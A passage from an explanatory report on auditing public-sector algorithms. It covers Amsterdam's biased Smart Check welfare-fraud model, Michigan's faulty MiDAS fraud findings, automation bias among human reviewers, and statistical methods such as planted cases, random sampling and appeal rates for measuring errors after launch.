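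### Finding and correcting bias

Amsterdam tested the first Smart Check model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

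Whether a model is biased depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| | Not Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

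The model treated people without Dutch nationality worse on the first three measures, but on the last, a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. No model can satisfy every measure when the share of applications that need investigating differs between groups. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this test needed investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones, so even a perfect model would have flagged the two groups at different rates. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

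To correct the bias, the city reweighted its training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose investigators had marked 70% of the non-Western cases and 45% of the Western ones as worth investigating, with 55% overall. The usual method gives each marked non-Western case a weight of 55/70, or 0.79, and each marked Western case 55/45, or 1.22. Unmarked cases get a weight of 1.5 if non-Western and 0.82 if Western. The weighted share of marked cases is then 55% in both groups, and the model no longer gains accuracy from data points that only indicate nationality.

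On the old data, this made Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between parents and people without children. The city had not checked the results for parents.

### What the pilot found

The city's register dates the pilot from April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be justified than theirs. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that the model was no more effective than the people it was meant to replace.

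The bias had also reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than others, and women 22% more likely than men. The register lists September 2023 as the end of use. In late November the councillor in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the city council he had stopped the pilot. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus Deloitte's fee.

The 22% gap between women and men is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If equal numbers of women and men applied, the pilot would have needed more than 300 wrong flags, about a fifth of all applications, to distinguish a gap that size from chance. But the pilot did not show that the model was fair either, which the city needed to know. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

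### Why the correction did not carry over

The most likely reason the bias reversed in the pilot is that the training data came from people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious. More than half of those cases were marked as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all applicants. Reweighting removed the link between nationality and suspicion among people who had been investigated, but that link could be weaker, or run the other way, among all applicants. Suppose non-Western applicants in the old data were wrongly flagged 8 percentage points more often, and reweighting shifted the scores enough to close that gap. If the gap among live applicants was only 3 points, the same shift would leave Western applicants wrongly flagged 5 points more often. The journalists did not establish the cause of the reversal.

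The difference in base rates also helps explain why the model flagged too many people. Suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that an investigation was justified, in data where half of the investigations were. If only 7% of live applications deserve investigation, the same score means a chance of about 9%. For the threshold to still correspond to a 56% chance, the city would have had to raise it to about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low and that this would have been easy to fix. But a new threshold would also have changed the fairness results, so the city would have had to test for fairness again.

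The labels were another weakness, because the city acknowledged that "worth investigating" was open to interpretation. Statistics Netherlands (CBS) had worked on fair algorithms with the University of Amsterdam and the city's executive. In CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, one of its researchers concludes that fairness formulas do not always work as promised, and that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends mainly on the quality of the original data.

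Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can only really be determined once it has occurred. Amsterdam's first test suggests this is slightly too pessimistic, because it found bias while the flags still had no consequences. Her argument still supports testing on current, unselected applicants before acting on any flag.

### Was the old process any better?

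In its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city states that the model judged applications better than a member of staff and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. These claims match the tests before the pilot, in which the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The pilot supported neither claim, but both were still in the entry after an update in September 2025.

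The earlier tests also found bias among caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping the pilot was a decision to return to a biased process. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said the group had always pointed this out, but it had never wanted the algorithm either.

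The pilot cannot settle this dispute because it had no proper comparison group. The Pulitzer Center's article says a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. The register suggests how both could be true. Staff checked the flagged applications and could refer others, but only after the model had sorted them. Their judgements were therefore not independent of the model, and the city could compare it only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period.

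The old process, though, did better on the city's main goal, which was to investigate fewer people. If about half of all flags are wrong under either system, 100 flags lead to 50 needless investigations and 150 lead to 75. The model would also have found more real problems. De Koning wanted another 12 months to refine it, and a higher threshold might well have reduced the number of flags. That was a reason to go back to silent testing, with caseworkers making the decisions in the meantime.

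### Designing a pilot that can give an answer

A better pilot would have had the caseworkers and the model screen every application independently. Investigators would then examine everyone flagged by either, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing which method, if any, had flagged each person. If the model alone had flagged someone, the check would not affect that person's benefits, as in the city's first test. This design would compare both methods on the same people and show what each one misses.

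The pilot's size depends on the smallest difference that would change the decision. Suppose the city would adopt the model only if it raised the share of justified flags from 50% to 60%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 390 flags from each method (a later section explains the arithmetic). At 7 flags per 100 applications and 400 applications a month, the pilot would last about 14 months. De Koning's request for another year was therefore realistic, and a pilot of three or four months was too short to detect the difference reliably.

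The city also needed to write down its measures and the results that would end the pilot before it started. For Smart Check, the rules might have been:

| Measure | When to check | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flags | After 400 applications | The model flags clearly more people than caseworkers do |
| Wrong flags per 100 applicants, by sex, nationality and parenthood | After 2,800 applications | One group's rate is at least 1.5 times another's, and the gap is wider than under caseworkers |
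| Share of flags that are justified | After 5,600 applications | The model is not clearly better than caseworkers |
| Problems found among people not flagged | After 5,600 applications | The model misses more than caseworkers do |

The first check takes little work because counting flags requires no investigations. Caseworkers would flag about 28 of the first 400 applications. If the model flagged 56, the city would know within a month that the threshold was wrong. The city could have found this out before the pilot by scoring a month of past applications that nobody had preselected.

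The fairness check takes longer because wrong flags are rare. At these rates, 2,800 applications would produce about 100 wrong flags, just enough to distinguish a 50% gap between two equally large groups from chance. A gap of 22% would take more than two years to confirm. The city would have to decide before the pilot whether it could accept that uncertainty, and should not start if it could not.

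Fixed checkpoints matter because a team that looks at the figures every week will eventually see a bad result by chance, or a good one that tempts it to stop early. If the team changes the threshold or the weights, it has to restart the count, because the earlier results came from a different model.

The same measures would show whether the caseworkers treat people fairly, which the city needs to know even if it rejects the model. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

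## Making human review able to overrule the system

Amsterdam's staff could drop any application that Smart Check had flagged. Agencies often rely on this kind of review to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but it works only if reviewers notice wrong recommendations and have the power to reject them. Michigan's examiners lacked that power. Reviewers who have it can still miss mistakes because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them.

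### Michigan's examiners

Examiners made some of Michigan's fraud findings, but they applied the same logic trees as the software, so an unanswered questionnaire led to a finding of fraud whether a person or the software decided the case.

The plaintiffs' files, which the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan reviewed in 2020, show how small a part staff could play in a decision. Hyon Pak had answered three questionnaires on paper in 2012, before MiDAS went live, and ignored two more because he took them for duplicates. In December 2014 an employee typed his old answers into MiDAS and opened the cases. About four hours later the software closed them, and the agency posted four fraud findings that day, which it eventually reversed. In Kristen Mendyk's file, an employee had opened the three cases, but the decisions were marked "batch", the label for an automatic step. The agency's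 witness still testified that an examiner had made the decisions.

CSG, the agency's consultancy, proposed having an examiner review each decision MiDAS recommended. The agency never adopted the proposal, which would have made it harder to overrule the software than to agree with it, because only examiners who disagreed would have had to send the case to a manager for approval. CSG also suggested offering claimants fewer questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud, in order to end the staff's reluctance to find fraud. Examiners who overruled the software would therefore have done extra work and drawn a manager's attention to the reluctance CSG wanted to end.

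### The 2017 review

In August 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished re-examining its fraud findings from the MiDAS period, apart from 4,955 cases already resolved on appeal. Its reversal rate for findings that the computer had resolved, 85%, is lower than the 93% that the Associated Press reported for the automated cases reviewed in 2016. If those cases belong to the larger computer-resolved group, subtraction gives the result for the rest of that group:

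| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer, reviewed in 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| By computer, all others | 17,768 | about 13,000 | about 73% |
| By computer, total | 40,195 | about 34,000 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| All findings reviewed | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

The overall total comes from SBAM, the small business association. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said the cases still under review had "some level of staff involvement", so the second row may include files like Pak's, which an employee opened but the software decided.

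The share of reversals falls as people get more involved, but this does not prove that investigators halved the error rate, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the second group as cases with both staff involvement and "contact with the claimant". A claimant who ticked "Other" on the questionnaire left the automatic process, while one who never replied stayed in it, so investigators probably received more of the cases in which somebody had given an explanation. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire, so the computer's group would have had more reversals even if investigators had been no better at judging evidence. A fair comparison would have required the agency to send flagged cases at random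 to the software or to an investigator, and reviewers to check both sets without knowing which had decided each case.

Even 44% is a poor result for findings that an investigator had handled, and averaged wages seem to be the main reason. According to the agency's interim figures, by May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872, about 4,950 of them because of averaged wages. Without those cases, about 1,920 reversals remain among 9,500 findings, or 20%. Some of the findings based on averages may have been right, because the agency reversed them unless the employer supplied weekly figures. But staff could hardly have caught the error while the agency treated an average as proof of what someone had earned in a given week.

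According to the agency, trained staff investigated and decided every fraud case after August 2015. Michigan Public (2016) reported that many people involved doubted this, and quoted John Philo of the Sugar Law Center saying that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases". The agency's case records could have helped settle this, since they showed which steps the software had taken and how quickly.

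### Reviewers with and without a reason

Dutch caseworkers knew that the childcare benefits model had put a claim on a list of risky ones, but not why. Amnesty International blames such secrecy for a lack of accountability and oversight. Without a reason, the caseworkers had no particular doubt to confirm or dismiss, so they could only search the whole claim for faults, under rules that let them stop a benefit over a missing document. There is still a case for hiding the reason, because a caseworker who knows that a claimant's nationality raised the score may treat that claimant with more suspicion.

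Caseworkers left unchanged or raised more than a third of the childcare benefits the model selected, so they did not simply follow it. Whether they were right about the others is unknown. When Dienst Toeslagen compared the model's cases with other checks, its reviewers recorded the steps caseworkers had taken but did not judge their decisions. The largest difference they found was that caseworkers more often applied the label "afwijkend behandelen" (handle differently) to claimants the model had selected, although this rarely led to further action. Caseworkers may have done so because they trusted the score, or because the claims were riskier.

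Amsterdam gave its reviewers much more information by showing them what had raised an applicant's score. According to the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, made the decision. The city wrote work instructions to discourage employees from trusting the model too much and trained them to use its output.

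As described, this is the best review process among the five cases. But the register does not report how often the first employee dropped a flag that should have been dropped, the one figure that would show whether the training worked. The three reviewers also may not work independently. If each catches half of the mistakes on their own, one in eight gets through, but if the second and third defer to the first, half get through.

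### How often people follow wrong advice

In recent experiments, people followed wrong advice in under 10% of decisions. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the general public followed incorrect advice from a decision aid in 9% of trials, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, but the cadets were no more willing than the public to follow correct advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a test in which medical experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their answer 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in the other 38 (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not make them abandon right answers more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

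These rates understate the risk because they are shares of all decisions, including those where the advice was right. If the AI system had been wrong in a quarter of the 560 assessments, for example, 38 harmful switches would mean that it misled the experts in 27% of those cases. An agency needs to know the share of wrong recommendations that its reviewers accept.

Discrimination is particularly hard for reviewers to catch, because they see one applicant at a time and bias may show up only when someone compares groups. In a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. Explaining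 the algorithm to reviewers may not help much. An article in The Parliament Magazine calling for mandatory tests of human oversight cites an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Experts doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output too readily. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts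 of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and rarely changed a decision to match the score. They said the algorithm relied too heavily on past records and lacked context.

People who disagree with a system can be wrong too. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at Sweden's public employment service. A model predicted each jobseeker's chances of finding work and recommended either a support programme or searching alone. Because jobseekers were matched with caseworkers more or less at random, Rambjer could estimate what would have happened if everyone had followed the model. The caseworkers' choices lowered the employment rate among people left to search alone by 1.3 percentage points, which suggests they were worse at identifying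 who could manage without help. Only 20% of caseworkers beat the model, which was itself weak (68% accuracy, against 57% for random guesses). Rambjer thinks caseworkers were partly pursuing other aims, so poor prediction does not explain the whole gap. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes one study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time and another in which a minority of judges outperformed the algorithm.

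### When review helps

The best recent evidence that people and software can work well together comes from a problem much like Michigan's. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 such requests a year in debt cases, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 92 requests from 2023 and 2024. The court, whose review was done entirely by people, had granted every one, even though six had defects serious enough for rejection.

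The researchers built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and quotes the passages in the file that support its answer. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. A random half saw the assistant's recommendations. Average accuracy was about 94% with the assistant and 88% without it, measured against the majority vote of three trained annotators. The aided students were also 26% faster.

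The aided students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students had judged correctly. Their accuracy improved mainly because they rejected fewer valid claims. The clearest benefit for people facing a wrongful judgment was that aided students caught 17 of 18 requests for too much money, while unaided students caught 11. Aided students caught 9 of 11 defects that should have defeated the whole case and unaided students caught 8, which is too close to show a difference.

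The four-hour study used students rather than court staff with a backlog, and the researchers want a trial in the court itself. But the assistant's design addresses what went wrong in Michigan. The assistant pointed reviewers to evidence they could check faster than they could find it themselves, and rejecting its answer took no more effort than accepting it.

### What reviewers need

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out conditions for real oversight. Reviewers must know that they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, be able to disagree without harming their careers, and see the reasons for a recommendation when they decide. Enough time should be another condition. Trained research assistants needed 14 minutes to check a Los Angeles case that the court handled in four.

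Freedom from penalty is the hardest of these to secure, because the pressure can be informal. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analyse an experiment from 2013 and 2014 in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, where 86 caseworkers dealt with 3,183 jobseekers. An algorithm predicted how long each person would be unemployed, and caseworkers saw the prediction for a random half. The predictions were meant to direct help to people at risk of long unemployment, but caseworkers put more effort into those with short predicted unemployment. Arni and Körtner suggest that supervisors would blame the caseworker if someone with good prospects stayed unemployed. This fits the data, though they inferred the motive from a model of behaviour.

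Research shows that judges follow bail recommendations partly because this protects them from blame if a defendant reoffends. A fraud examiner has a similar incentive to approve the software's finding. If managers investigate only the overrides that turn out badly, approving will be the safer choice, so they should check as many approvals as overrides. Sweden's employment service required staff to give a reason for one kind of deviation from the algorithm's recommendation and to get a committee's approval for another. Such requirements may be sensible if tests show that the model usually makes better decisions than staff and a mistake means someone loses a place on a programme. When the finding is an accusation of fraud, approving it should take at least as much work as rejecting it.

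An agency can check each condition from its own records:

| Condition | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | How often reviewers open the source documents | They approve findings without opening them |
| Time | Minutes spent per case | Much less than a trained person needs for a full check |
| Authority | Which outcomes the rules allow | A rule dictates the result, as in Michigan |
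| No penalty | Extra steps needed to disagree | Overriding takes longer than approving |

### Override rates and planted cases

The override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that reviewers reject. It costs almost nothing to calculate and can expose an empty review process within days. In Michigan, the rate for unanswered questionnaires would have been zero, because the rules allowed no other result. A rate above zero is harder to interpret. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 fraud recommendations:

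| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 95 | 100 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 45 | 40 |
| Override rate | 14% | 14% |
| False accusations that go through | 5 | 400 |

To tell the offices apart, a manager can plant cases with known answers among the live ones. If 50 of the planted recommendations are wrong, reviewers in office A will reject about 47 of them and those in office B about 10. Fifty is enough to show a difference this large. Another 50 with correct recommendations show whether reviewers are rejecting too much. With both results, the manager can also estimate how often the system itself is wrong:

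share of wrong recommendations = (override rate − share of correct ones rejected) ÷ (share of wrong ones rejected − share of correct ones rejected)

For office A this gives (0.14 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05), or 10%, and for office B (0.14 − 0.08) ÷ (0.20 − 0.08), or 50%. The estimate for office B is fragile, because it would rise to 86% if reviewers there rejected 15% of wrong recommendations instead of 20%. The method works well only where reviewers are good at spotting mistakes and the planted mistakes resemble real ones.

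Michigan could have drawn its planted cases from the 150 closed claims in the back-test described earlier, once two examiners had established the facts. The cases would need to look like live ones without triggering any letters or debts. Staff should know that the agency plants cases but not which ones, and managers should use the results to judge the process, not individuals. A few of the planted cases should be ones the system failed to flag, since reviewers also need to notice what it missed.

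When reviewers approve wrong recommendations, the manager can repeat the test with different cases, changing one condition at a time. If reviewers do better with twice as long per case, they had too little time. If they do better with the payroll records, the case file had too little information. Michigan's examiners would probably have approved every planted case with an unanswered questionnaire, because the logic trees required it. If the agency had then let them decide on the evidence and they had rejected most of those findings, it would have learned that its rules were at fault rather than its staff.

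## Measuring errors after launch with samples and appeals

Planted cases test the reviewers, but to learn how many live decisions are wrong, an agency has to investigate a random sample of them from scratch. Michigan could have started doing this in MiDAS's first week, and five cases would have been enough to reveal the problem.

### Five cases a week

The procedure is short:

1. Before launch, managers write down what counts as an error, the highest error rate they will tolerate and the number of errors that will raise an alarm.
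2. Each week, a computer picks a few cases at random from all the decisions issued that week.
3. Investigators who do not answer to the system's managers contact the claimant and the employer, collect the records and reach their own decision.
4. The agency counts the wrong decisions and compares the number with the alarm level.

Suppose Michigan had tolerated a 10% error rate in its fraud findings and set the alarm at three errors in five cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of exactly x errors in n cases is

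P(x) = [n! ÷ (x! × (n − x)!)] × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

With p = 0.1 and n = 5, this gives 0.81% for three errors, 0.045% for four and 0.001% for five, or about 0.9% in all. With p = 0.93, the reversal rate in the 2016 review of automated findings, the chance of three or more errors is 99.7%. The alarm behaves like this at other error rates:

| True error rate | Chance of an alarm in one week | Average wait for an alarm |
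|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 117 weeks |
| 20% | 5.8% | 17 weeks |
| 30% | 16% | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 50% | 2 weeks |
| 93% | 99.7% | 1 week |

Five cases can be enough to raise an alarm, even if an agency objects that they cannot represent tens of thousands. If three of the five are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so the sample is too small for an estimate. But a true rate of 10% would rarely produce that many errors. The total number of decisions makes almost no difference, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

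If the agency repeats the check every week, it has a 36% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the true error rate stays at exactly 10%. It can draw five more cases after each alarm and act only if the second check also fails. This lowers the chance of acting on a false alarm during the year to about 0.4%, while a system that is wrong 93% of the time would still fail both checks 99.4% of the time.

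The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Operations Guide* (2013), written for a random audit programme that every state runs, allows 9.11 hours per investigation, so checking five cases would have taken only about 46 hours. MiDAS produced an average of about 700 fraud findings a week over its 22 months. If the first sample had taken four weeks to investigate, the agency would have known about the problem after roughly 2,800 findings instead of 67,700.

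A fraud finding can be wrong even when the claimant was overpaid. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in August 2017 that in most of the fraud findings it reversed, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. An investigator should therefore decide separately whether the agency overpaid and whether the claimant meant to deceive it. Fraud findings that remain unclear because nobody can reach the claimant or the employer should count as errors, since the agency has to prove fraud.

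Investigators should also record the cause of each error. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72% of reversals to averaged wages, 7.5% to information it received after its decision, and 5% to cases with no overpayment at all. If one fault causes 72% of all errors, five wrong findings have a 98% chance of including at least two with that fault, so a handful of cases could have pointed to the averaging rule.

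### Smaller differences need more cases

Few systems are as bad as MiDAS. Suppose an agency tolerates 20% errors and wants to know if the true rate has reached 30%. The number of cases it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the tolerated rate and p₁ the rate the agency wants to catch. The number 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the true rate is p₀ (a one-sided test, because only rates above the limit matter). The number 0.842 gives an 80% chance of an alarm when the true rate is p₁, which statisticians call 80% power. For 20% and 30%:

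n = [(1.645 × 0.4 + 0.842 × 0.458) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 109

So the agency needs about 110 cases and should raise the alarm at about 30 errors. At five cases a week, that takes 22 weeks. Telling a 25% error rate from a 20% one takes about 420 cases, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed.

To publish its error rate, an agency also needs a margin of error. For a random sample, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share of sampled cases that are wrong and n is the number of cases sampled. If 30% of 100 cases are wrong, the margin is 9 percentage points either way. With 400 cases and the same error rate, it is 4.5 points.

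### What appeals show

Appeals require no extra investigation by the agency, since a judge examines the case anyway, and in Michigan they gave a strong warning. The state's auditor general, who examines agencies for the legislature, published audits of MiDAS in February 2016 and of services to claimants that April. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* reports the February finding that judges affirmed the agency's decision in only 8% of claimants' appeals against fraud findings. The backlog of appeals on all issues passed 26,000 in April 2015.

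FOX 17 lists the other 92% as reversed, dismissed, modified or remanded, so not all of them were acquittals. A modified decision can leave part of the finding in place, and a remanded case goes back to the agency. Many dismissals, though, probably meant that the accusation had no basis. In Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin*, John Philo of the Sugar Law Center describes dozens of hearings at which the agency's own representative could find no basis for fraud and dropped the case.

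Judges also affirmed only 21% of the agency's decisions in cases that did not involve fraud. They affirmed fraud findings even less often, but the agency was losing or abandoning most appeals of every kind. The agency preferred a different figure, that judges had reversed or modified 41% of its decisions in the year to September 2016. The two figures are compatible because the 41% leaves out dismissals and remands, and covers a year that began after the automatic fraud decisions had ended.

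The state's trade union federation drew a bolder conclusion. Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home* took the 8% figure to mean that the computer had falsely convicted innocent workers "92% of the time". That does not follow, because the audit figure covers only people who appealed. If a is the share of decisions that people appeal and v is the share of appeals they win, the overall error rate lies between

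a × v and a × v + (1 − a)

If people appeal 10% of decisions and win 92% of those appeals, the error rate is somewhere between 9.2% and 99.2%. The lower limit assumes that every decision nobody appealed was right, and the upper limit assumes that they were all wrong.

Michigan is a rare case where the true error rate within such a range later became clearer, because the agency reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed. Judges had resolved 4,955 fraud cases and 62,784 had gone without an appeal, so about 7% of findings reached a judge. Applying the auditor's 92% to the appealed cases gives a possible overall error rate of 7% to 99%. The agency's review then reversed 70% of the unappealed findings, which puts the overall rate at about 72%, some 20 points below the rate among appealed cases. The comparison is rough because the 92% includes cases that judges only modified or sent back, and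 the agency pointed out that hearings often bring out facts it had not been given before.

The bias could run the other way in another system if the people with the strongest cases are the least able to appeal. Michigan made appealing difficult in several ways. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that many claimants learned of the fraud finding only after the 30 days for an appeal had passed. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the lawsuit is named, owed $34,475 under a finding posted to her online account in May 2015, nearly two years after her benefits ended. She said she learned of it months later when she filed for bankruptcy, although her testimony suggests she had some idea earlier.

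Claimants who did appeal needed money and persistence. *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent* (Kruth, 2015) describes George Patterson, a millwright who kept a ledger of his jobs and benefits. He spent $2,000 he had set aside for taxes on a lawyer to fight an $18,000 demand. The judge found no evidence of fraud, but the agency then accused him of fraud again for the same period. David Vela, an electrician, first heard of his fraud finding when he began losing a quarter of his pay each week. The agency had sent the notice to the wrong address two years before.

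Appeal decisions also come late, and a backlog delays them further. Vela's hearing took place in April 2015, the month the queue peaked. Michelle Davison, whose questionnaire had gone to an old address, won a late appeal in May 2017, 21 months after the agency had switched off the automatic decisions. An agency that waits for a reliable overturn rate may be measuring decisions it made a year or two earlier.

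An agency can still base an alarm on appeals if it uses the first ones that judges decide. Suppose it would accept losing half of them, and sets the alarm to go off if it loses at least 15 of the first 20. If its true loss rate were 50%, the alarm would go off by chance about 2% of the time. At Michigan's 92%, it would go off 99.6% of the time. After an alarm, the agency could check a random sample of all its findings to estimate how many were wrong.

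### Signals that need no investigation

An agency can also count other warning signs in its own records. In Michigan, the most obvious was the number of fraud accusations. Kruth reports over 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, more than five times the yearly average. *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud* gives nearly 27,000, about double the 2012 total, citing a memo to the US Department of Labor from Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for unemployed workers. Both comparisons can be right only if the agency had already found far more fraud than usual in 2012. Even if accusations only doubled, they rose from about 260 a week to 520, while chance alone would move a weekly count of 260 by about 30 either way.

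The growth in penalties and interest was just as visible. Michigan Public reports that the amount in the agency's contingent fund rose from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. But the agency had bought MiDAS to find more fraud, so managers could take both increases as signs of success. They could find out whether the extra fraud was real only by investigating some of the cases.

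Returned mail is harder to mistake for a sign that a system is working. *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency* (Detroit Free Press, 2016) reports that the auditor general's April audit found the agency had repeatedly sent notices to addresses from which earlier letters had come back as undeliverable. The auditor also criticised the agency for inferring fraud from answers to innocuous questions and for giving claimants too few details to defend themselves. The agency agreed and said it had made changes. Matching returned letters against fraud findings would have identified people who probably did not know they had been accused. Staff could have put those findings on hold until they had reached the people concerned.

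| What to count each week | Worrying pattern | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| New accusations | A sudden jump after launch | The system finds fraud that staff missed |
| Findings that rest on an unanswered questionnaire | A large share, especially among claimants contacted by email | Some guilty people avoid answering |
| Letters returned as undeliverable | Fraud findings against the same people | Claimants moved without telling the agency |
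| Appeals waiting for a judge | A growing queue | Too few judges |
| Appeals won, by group | One group wins much more often | That group appeals only when its case is strong |

The first four counts are available within weeks of launch. None of them gives an error rate, but the agency can use each to decide where to look first. If the number of unanswered questionnaires looks suspicious, for example, the agency can draw an extra sample from the findings in those cases alone and keep the result separate from that of the general sample.

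### People the system leaves alone

A sample of fraud findings gives no information about the fraud the system misses. Selective labels, the gap in the records that distorted the Dutch training data, remain a problem after launch unless the agency also checks some people the system did not flag.

Errors among unflagged people are usually rare, so a sample may contain none. That does not mean there are none in the population. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

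p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If investigators check a random sample of 300 unflagged people and find no missed cases, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all unflagged people are missed cases. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In the invented fraud test from the first section, the system flagged 1,160 of 10,000 claims, 180 of them correctly. Suppose the agency checks 300 of the 8,840 unflagged claims and finds no fraud. Up to 1% of the unflagged claims, or 88, could still be fraudulent, so the system may have caught as few as 180 of 268 fraudulent claims, a sensitivity of 67%. It actually missed 20, a sensitivity of 90%. A sample of 300 would contain none of those 20 about half the time. To bring the upper limit down to 20 missed claims, the agency would have to check more than 1,300.

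An agency can get more information from the same number of checks by taking more of them where mistakes are likely, for instance among claims that scored just below the threshold. It then has to weight each result by the number of claims it represents. If staff check half of the claims near the threshold and one in 40 of the rest, each missed case they find counts as two in the first group and 40 in the second. Choosing the most suspicious claims by hand would not work, because nobody would know how many others each one represented.

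Whether an agency should pay to check unflagged cases depends on the harm of missing one. A patient whose sepsis is missed may die, so hospitals need to measure sensitivity, and they usually learn the outcome without extra checks. A benefits office that misses fraud only loses money, but it still needs to check a few unflagged claims to know whether the people it flags are more likely to be at fault than everyone else.

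### Comparing groups while the system is in use

An acceptable overall error rate can hide a bad one for a particular group. Finding out takes more cases than checking one rate against a limit, since both groups' rates are uncertain. The number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The figure is 1.96 instead of 1.645 because either group could be worse off. Telling 20% from 30% takes about 290 cases in each group, or 580 altogether, compared with 110 for the same difference against a fixed limit.

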